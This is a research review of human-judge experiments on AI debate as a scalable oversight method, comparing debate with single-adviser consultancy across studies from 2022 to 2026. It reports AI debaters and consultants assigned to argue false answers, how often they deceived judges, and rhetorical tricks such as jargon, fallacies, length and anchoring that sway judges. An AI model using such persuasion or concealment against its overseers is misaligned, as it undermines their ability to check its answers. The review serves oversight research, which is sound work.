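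The researchers recruited 30 people with strong general reasoning skills through Pareto, a company that supplies workers for such tasks, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each person answered 24 easier practice questions and then saw the correct answers. In the second, they answered 24 harder questions without feedback. The researchers then kept 21 of them, based on how often each agreed with other judges and how well each explained their decisions. They avoided selecting on accuracy because they wanted a method that would work when nobody knows the answers.

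The judges then spent five weeks on preliminary experiments, making 2,362 judgments, or about 112 each. The main test came next, with 47 questions over four weeks. The judging took more than 1,000 hours in total. If those hours cover all 6,476 judgments the project collected, each took a little over nine minutes on average.

The judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The 60% comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, because judges who had already seen a question couldn't answer it as if for the first time. Debate's 28-point gain over the question and answers alone is therefore less certain than its ten-point gain over consultancy, which came from a single set of questions.

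It is unclear how much the weeks of practice contributed. In the preliminary experiments that used GPT-4 models, judges' accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% in debates they only read, so they were already doing well before the main test. The questions and debaters also changed between these experiments, which could hide an improvement in the judges.

Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts and explanations for every wrong answer. Poor use of evidence by the honest debater contributed to 67% of the mistakes in debate, and the judge's inattention to 25%. Accuracy fell when the researchers later gave the judges debates between weaker models. The researchers conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did.

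### What differed between the experiments

The table compares the two-turn experiment with the two later ones. The accuracy figures in the second column were measured with human debaters, and those in the third with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater.

| | Parrish and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 16 freelancers, the better half of 32 | 19 university employees, most with debating experience | 21 of 30 recruits, after two weeks of training and tests |
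| Incentive | Gains and losses of up to 60 cents an answer | Hourly pay and a leaderboard | $35 an hour |
| Access to the story | Up to five minutes per judgment | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Time for the arguments | Part of the same five minutes | No limit, but a small penalty per extra turn | Three rounds, very roughly nine minutes in all |
| Questions to the debaters | None | After every round | In half of the debates and consultancies, roughly |
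| Debaters | Freelance writers, one argument and one rebuttal each way | Mostly competitive student debaters | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts |
| Comparison | Same story and quotations, no arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy, or no transcript |
| Correct with debate | 72% (78% of answers given) | 84% | 88% |
| Correct in the comparison | 75% (81% of answers given) | 74% | 78%, or 60% with no transcript |

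The freelancers in the first column were paid according to whether each answer was right, whereas the other two teams paid by the hour. If paying for accuracy made debate work, the first team should have found the largest benefit. The student debaters, though, probably cared more about beating their friends on a leaderboard than they would have about 60 cents. But none of the teams measured how hard the judges tried, or randomly assigned an incentive while keeping everything else the same.

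The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy is also hard to explain by motivation. A judge who tries harder should do better in both, so effort would produce a gap only if it helped more when there are two debaters. That is possible, because a careful judge can follow up on an opponent's objections. But the judges in Michael and colleagues' AI debates had the same leaderboard and the same chance to follow up on objections, and there was no gap.

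Michael and colleagues offer three other explanations for why their result differs from the earlier ones. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always had to expect the opponent to respond. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't see the story, whereas judges in the earlier experiments might have learned so much from skimming it that they hardly needed the arguments.

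The 2024 results suggest that the first two aren't necessary for debate to help. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds and still found a benefit. Their judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions during the debate or only read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues call this surprising, since questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which also used reading questions, found that a language-model judge was equally accurate after one turn and after two.

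The remaining explanations are the hidden story and the skill of the debaters, and Khan and colleagues stress both. Judges in their debates were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which fits Michael and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4 may not have argued well enough for debate to help. Khan and colleagues also argue that a judge has to depend on the debaters for information, since otherwise she can ignore them and rely on what she knows. They tried debates on general-knowledge and reasoning tests in which the judge and debaters were copies of one model with the same information. Debate mostly made the judge less accurate than when it answered alone.

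### Were the results really in conflict?

The experiments may disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different benefits. Parrish and colleagues showed their comparison group the quotations that both sides had chosen, and tested whether the written arguments added anything. The later teams compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser gave the judge quotations from only one side. Unlike consultancy judges, their debate judges saw the other side's evidence and objections.

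The quoted evidence may have been more useful than the arguments. In the 2022 experiments, quotations made judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not improve their accuracy further. Khan and colleagues found something similar when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. It was much more accurate with the debaters' quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, and it was least accurate with arguments alone. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

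*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* comes close to separating the effect of having both sides from the effect of letting them reply to each other. Besides debates and single consultants, its judge read arguments from pairs of consultants who defended opposite answers without replying to each other. On the easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On the harder ones, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. So most of the benefit came from having both sides, and the replies added a few points at most. A human judge might benefit more from the replies.

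Which side picks the quotations also matters. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges saw more of the story in consultancies than in debates (5.8% compared with 3.5%), but were less accurate in consultancies. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the line that settles the question.

If this reading is right, debate helped judges who couldn't see the story by giving them the relevant passages from both sides, which the freelancers in 2022 already had. The freelancers also had less room to improve, because they answered about 75% of questions correctly without any arguments, whereas the later judges started at or not far above chance. The later teams also kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, which would have removed many of the debatable ones that worried Parrish and colleagues.

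A team could check this by showing one group of human judges a debate and another group only the quotations from it. Neither group would see the story. If both groups did equally well, the early results would be consistent with each other. Offering a large bonus to a random half of each group would show whether motivation also matters.

### Motivated judges against a single adviser

The consultancies in these experiments also provide evidence on one-sided persuasion, with better judges than most studies have. The judges had practised, their employers paid them well or ranked them, and they knew that the adviser was wrong half the time. They could also question the adviser themselves in all of Michael and colleagues' consultancies and roughly half of Khan and colleagues'. In the rest, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the judge read the transcript.

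Dishonest human consultants still deceived Michael and colleagues' judges 40% of the time, although the judges had by then learned several ways to question them. Judges asked for the lines around a quotation, requested passages from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned, and presented the opposing case to see whether the consultant could find evidence against it. The consultants also learned, among other things, to appear cooperative when a judge asked for evidence on the other side, and to say that the story contained none.

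The judges' scores were worse than their accuracy suggests. They averaged −1.24 in human consultancies, below the −1 they would have earned by saying 50% and stopping immediately. The penalty for extra turns lowered their average by at most 0.2. The judges were right 74% of the time, so if they had said 74% in every session, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. They lost the rest by being too sure, particularly when they were wrong. In debates, they were also overconfident when they claimed at least 95% confidence, as they were right in 88% of those cases. But their average score in debates was better, at −0.89.

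Khan and colleagues' judges also did worse when the consultant was dishonest. Since they were wrong in 22% of consultancies overall, dishonest consultants must have deceived them between 22% and 44% of the time.

GPT-4 was much worse at lying than the students. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Judges found that if they asked it for a summary of the whole story, or for its view of the other answer, it would often reveal that it was lying. Newer models may not, since GPT-5 never conceded to Jones and colleagues' participants.

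More effort might have prevented some of the mistakes. Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge had been too trusting in 14% of the failed consultancies and inattentive in 11%. But in 74%, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant, as in 52% of the failures that Michael and colleagues studied. Judges often asked for the evidence, but when nothing turned up, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was honest and had nothing to show them or was dishonest and hiding it.

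## How do paid online judges do when AI debaters argue both sides?

The judges who did well with debate in 2023 and 2024 had practised for weeks or were competing on a leaderboard. Companies that need thousands of verdicts would probably hire judges through Prolific, and those judges have less reason to try. An opposing debater that points out the flaws in a false argument might partly make up for their lower motivation.

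Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 recruited judges through Prolific. Two of them suggest that having a second AI argue the other side helps protect these judges against a persuasive AI. In the third, judges did about as well as chance, but that experiment wasn't designed to measure protection.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people on Prolific and chose 68 judges who already held strong views, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims, such as how well homemade masks work, that experts had checked against scientific papers.

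For each claim, a judge gave an answer, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. The debaters and consultants were all GPT-4o with relevant sources to cite, and the judge could question them. Consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Format | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Change (points) |
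|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2 | 71.1 | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4 | 55.9 | −7.5 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0 | 69.0 | +7.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3 | 64.3 | +5.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both sceptics and mainstream judges. Rahman and colleagues report a much smaller benefit for sceptics, 4.7 points compared with 15.2, because they measure the benefit as the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. That difference is smaller for sceptics because consultancy also raised their accuracy, while it lowered mainstream judges' accuracy. The 4.7-point difference wasn't statistically significant and, by a rough calculation, neither is the gap between 4.7 and 15.2.

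When the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges fell from 64% correct to 29%, but sceptics fell only from 58% to 47%. When it argued for the right answer, both groups improved by a little over 20 points. On these claims, then, the people who doubted the scientific consensus were better at telling an honest consultant from a dishonest one. Perhaps mainstream judges were too ready to believe an AI that cited papers for whatever it was arguing. Each group had only 34 people, so a larger study could easily find something different.

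An opponent made a big difference to judges who had started out right. The table combines both groups.

| What the judge heard | Started right, ended wrong (%) | Started wrong, ended right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 51 | 19 |
| One consultant arguing for the right answer | 10 | 75 |
| Two debaters | 15 | 45 |

A dishonest AI consultant arguing alone persuaded half of these judges to abandon a correct answer. When a second AI argued for the truth, only 15% ended up wrong, not much more than the 10% who switched to the wrong answer after a consultant had correctly agreed with them.

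Debate corrected 45% of the judges who had started out wrong, whereas an honest consultant corrected 75% (last column). Whether debate is the better choice therefore depends on how often a single consultant would be honest. On these figures, consultants who were right 70% of the time would have left judges about as accurate as debate did, and more reliable consultants would have left them more accurate.

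In the latest version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues add claims about climate change and report that debate led consultancy by 10 points on COVID-19 and 4 points on climate. Consultancy was a tougher comparison on climate because the consultants there chose their own side and were mostly right. Debate's remaining lead is mildly encouraging, but the drop in its size can't be attributed to the consultants alone because the claims were different too.

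Debate also gave judges a better idea of how much they knew than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this on the COVID-19 claims with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the correct answer, so lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. If we read the judges' confidence ratings as probabilities, consultancy judges did worse than someone who always says 50%, which scores 0.25, and debate judges did only slightly better.

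The reported averages, 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates per participant, imply that all 68 people judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates. The two sets of judges started out about equally accurate, so the difference in who took part probably doesn't explain a ten-point lead.

### Technologies that few people know about

Carro and colleagues picked subjects on which most people have no firm opinion, such as controlled nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Debates had three rounds and no more than about 600 words, which most people can read in two or three minutes. Judges couldn't question the debaters and were told not to look anything up.

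In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest debater mentioned Concorde, while the dishonest one argued that supersonic airliners didn't work and so couldn't have been banned. A judge who had heard of Concorde could settle this without training.

Judges in the main debate condition earned an average of £16.93 an hour. Carro and colleagues mention some bonuses, but none for correct answers. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast.

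Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, where judges could question a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point rise is probably too large to expect again, because these judges started out worse than guessing and so had unusual room to improve. Half of them had been wrong about the general topic, for example by believing that no supersonic aircraft had ever been built successfully, and few of those chose the correct specific statement. Two other groups of judges with less unlucky starting points provide a comparison. They read debates in the same way and answered again before discussing the question with other people or with AIs.

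| Judges | Number | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | +16.3 |
| Later discussed it with people | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 | +11.0 |
| Later discussed it with AIs | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 | +3.8 |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5 | 58.6 | +10.2 |

Taken together, the groups gained about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 16. This combined result is stronger evidence that debate helps than the headline result, but it suggests a smaller effect.

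Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Judges in all three debate groups improved by about 13 points more than the consultancy judges did, but only 80 people had a consultancy, so the interval runs from about −3 to 28. Those 80 also earned less per hour, £11.48 on average, which may be because they had to think of questions to ask and took longer than the researchers had planned for. Still, pay and format differed together, so the comparison doesn't separate any effect of pay from the effect of format.

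Of the 324 debate judges, 16% of those who started out right ended up wrong. The debates corrected 35% of those who started out wrong. The 16% is close to the 15% in the COVID-19 debates, which is a little surprising because the debaters, subjects and judges were different.

However, people who had the wrong idea of the whole topic still did worse than chance after reading both sides. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 44%, while accuracy among people who had the right general idea rose from 65% to 70%. The main debate group shows the same pattern. It also isn't clear that judges learned anything they could apply beyond the statement they were judging, since the gain on related questions, mentioned earlier, wasn't statistically significant.

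### More judges, or AI judges

A company that finds careful judges too expensive could hire several careless ones and take the majority's answer. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting their debate judges into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges got more weight, compared with about 59% for individuals. Three judges cost three times as much as one, so this is an expensive way to gain four to seven points. Having judges actually talk to each other did not improve accuracy. Those who discussed the debate they had read for three to ten minutes went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

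AI judges don't need a bonus to read a whole debate. Rahman and colleagues found that, with debate, AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when given human-like personas that included beliefs about COVID-19, and 69.8% of the time without personas. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

Carro and colleagues got more mixed results from AI judges. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but it had no significant effect on several other large models, and it lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small model from Google, from 72% to 48%. The large models probably had most of the facts before the debate, so it could add little. A company can't rely on judges' prior knowledge when it supervises an AI on questions that no judge knows the answer to.

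### Detective stories with one side rewritten

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks still work when somebody argues the other side. (This isn't the Liu who ran the paid quiz.) Language models wrote debates about four short detective stories. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had blamed most often.

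The 369 judges read one debate each and never saw the story. They received $4.50 for a task that should have taken 15 minutes, plus $0.50 if they named the culprit. Liu and colleagues had planned a $1 bonus but halved it for budgetary reasons. Suppose that rereading the debate would raise a judge's chance of being right from 50% to 70%. She would earn 10 cents more on average, which is 20 seconds' pay at her hourly rate, so if she cared only about money, she would not reread it.

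The software kept the next speech closed until someone reading at 600 words a minute, far faster than most people read, would have finished the current one. The total wait was between 61 and 83 seconds per debate. Liu and colleagues also discarded 29 people who had read faster than 400 words a minute, so everyone who remained had spent at least about a minute and a half on the text. These checks rule out people who clicked straight through, but they can't ensure that the rest thought about what they read.

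In 64 of the 68 debates, one debater's case had been rewritten to exploit a bias. The rewrite made the case longer, added professional-sounding jargon, included a logical fallacy, or kept returning to the facts from the debater's own opening speech to anchor the judge on them. Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when the first speaker's case was the rewritten one, and 50% of the time when the second speaker's was. The average shift towards the rewritten side is half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant by itself.

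Liu and colleagues first had six language models judge each version, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated another. The 8.6 points are therefore weak evidence of how far ordinary jargon sways people. They are more relevant to debaters that developers train to win, since such training would also keep whatever worked on a judge.

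The experiment also gave the tricks an unfair advantage. The opponent's speeches stayed the same when the other side's case changed, so the opponent couldn't object to the new fallacy or explain the jargon. Debate is supposed to protect careless judges through such replies. The result shows that a second speaker alone isn't enough to protect them.

The longer versions also contained an extra reason supporting the accusation. Judges who moved towards them may have been responding partly to the length and partly, and sensibly, to the additional evidence.

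In the four debates that nobody rewrote, judges chose the first speaker's suspect 71% of the time. Rewriting the first speaker's case didn't raise that figure, but rewriting the second speaker's case raised the second speaker's share from 29% to 50%. Perhaps the tricks only help a debater who is behind. This is weak evidence, because only 72 people judged the original debates and there was just one per story.

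### Does it help to speak first?

Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% of the time when the honest debater spoke second. But the honest debater always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could simply mean that the first pair of mysteries was easier. If speaking order does explain the whole gap, it had a larger effect than any of the tricks.

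As a rough check, the six model judges gave 5 correct verdicts out of 12 on the original debates for the two stories in which the honest debater went first, and 8 out of 12 for the other two. If anything, the first pair was harder for the models, which makes a real advantage for the first speaker more believable. Liu and colleagues could settle this by running the same four stories with the order reversed.

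Across all the debates, the judges were right about 52% of the time, and the figure for the original debates was almost the same. Even with an opposing debater, a small bonus and enforced reading time, they did no better than chance. Nobody judged a case with only one side's argument, so a dishonest debater arguing alone might have misled judges much more.

Judges had trouble noticing the tricks. They reported biased argument in 55% of the rewritten debates and 49% of the originals. Only 30% correctly identified the altered side, and they chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% compared with 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a trick may lead people to discount it. But they asked about bias after the verdict, and voting against a debater may make people more likely to call that debater biased.

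What judges focused on seems to have affected their accuracy in at least one story, about a stolen diamond necklace. The thief wore pointed heels, which left marks in the carpet, while the innocent colonel had large coat pockets. 29 of the 34 judges who based their explanation on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Telling judges to focus on physical clues would have helped with the first story but not the second, and judges can't know in advance which kind of story they have.

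### Did anyone vary how hard the judges tried?

| | Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | Carro and colleagues, all debate judges | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this claim true? | Which of two statements is true? | Which of two suspects is guilty? |
| Debates per judge | About nine | One | One |
| Time or reading | About 11 minutes a claim | Up to about 600 words | Roughly 600 to 800 words |
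| Could question the debaters | Yes | No | No |
| Could draw on | General knowledge and cited sources | General knowledge | The debate itself |
| Correct before (%) | 63 | 48 | – |
| Correct after (%) | 70 | 59 | 52 |

A bonus for accuracy doesn't explain this pattern. The detective judges had one and did no better than chance, while Carro and colleagues describe none for their judges, who improved. The difference in the fifth row of the table looks like a more promising explanation. Judges bring some knowledge to a debate about masks or Concorde, but they know only what the debaters choose to mention about an invented necklace. Judges in the earlier reading experiments couldn't see the story either, but they had quotations that software had checked. This explanation is a guess, since the three studies differ in many other ways, including how misleading the wrong answer was.

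None of the three experiments randomly varied pay, time or expertise. Liu and colleagues asked judges about their experience and found no sign that it protected them. Judges who knew the technique used in their debate followed it as often as those who didn't. Those very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew little about them. But the judges reported their own experience, and familiarity with detective stories is not the same as a detective's expertise.

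Recchia and colleagues did randomise the news of a bonus, but it didn't reward judges' own accuracy.

Liu and colleagues could have paid half of their judges the $1 they had first planned and the other half 50 cents, but with 369 judges, they probably wouldn't have learned much. The difference between the two groups' shifts would have had a standard error of nearly 6 points. Even if the extra 50 cents had made people immune to the tricks, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.
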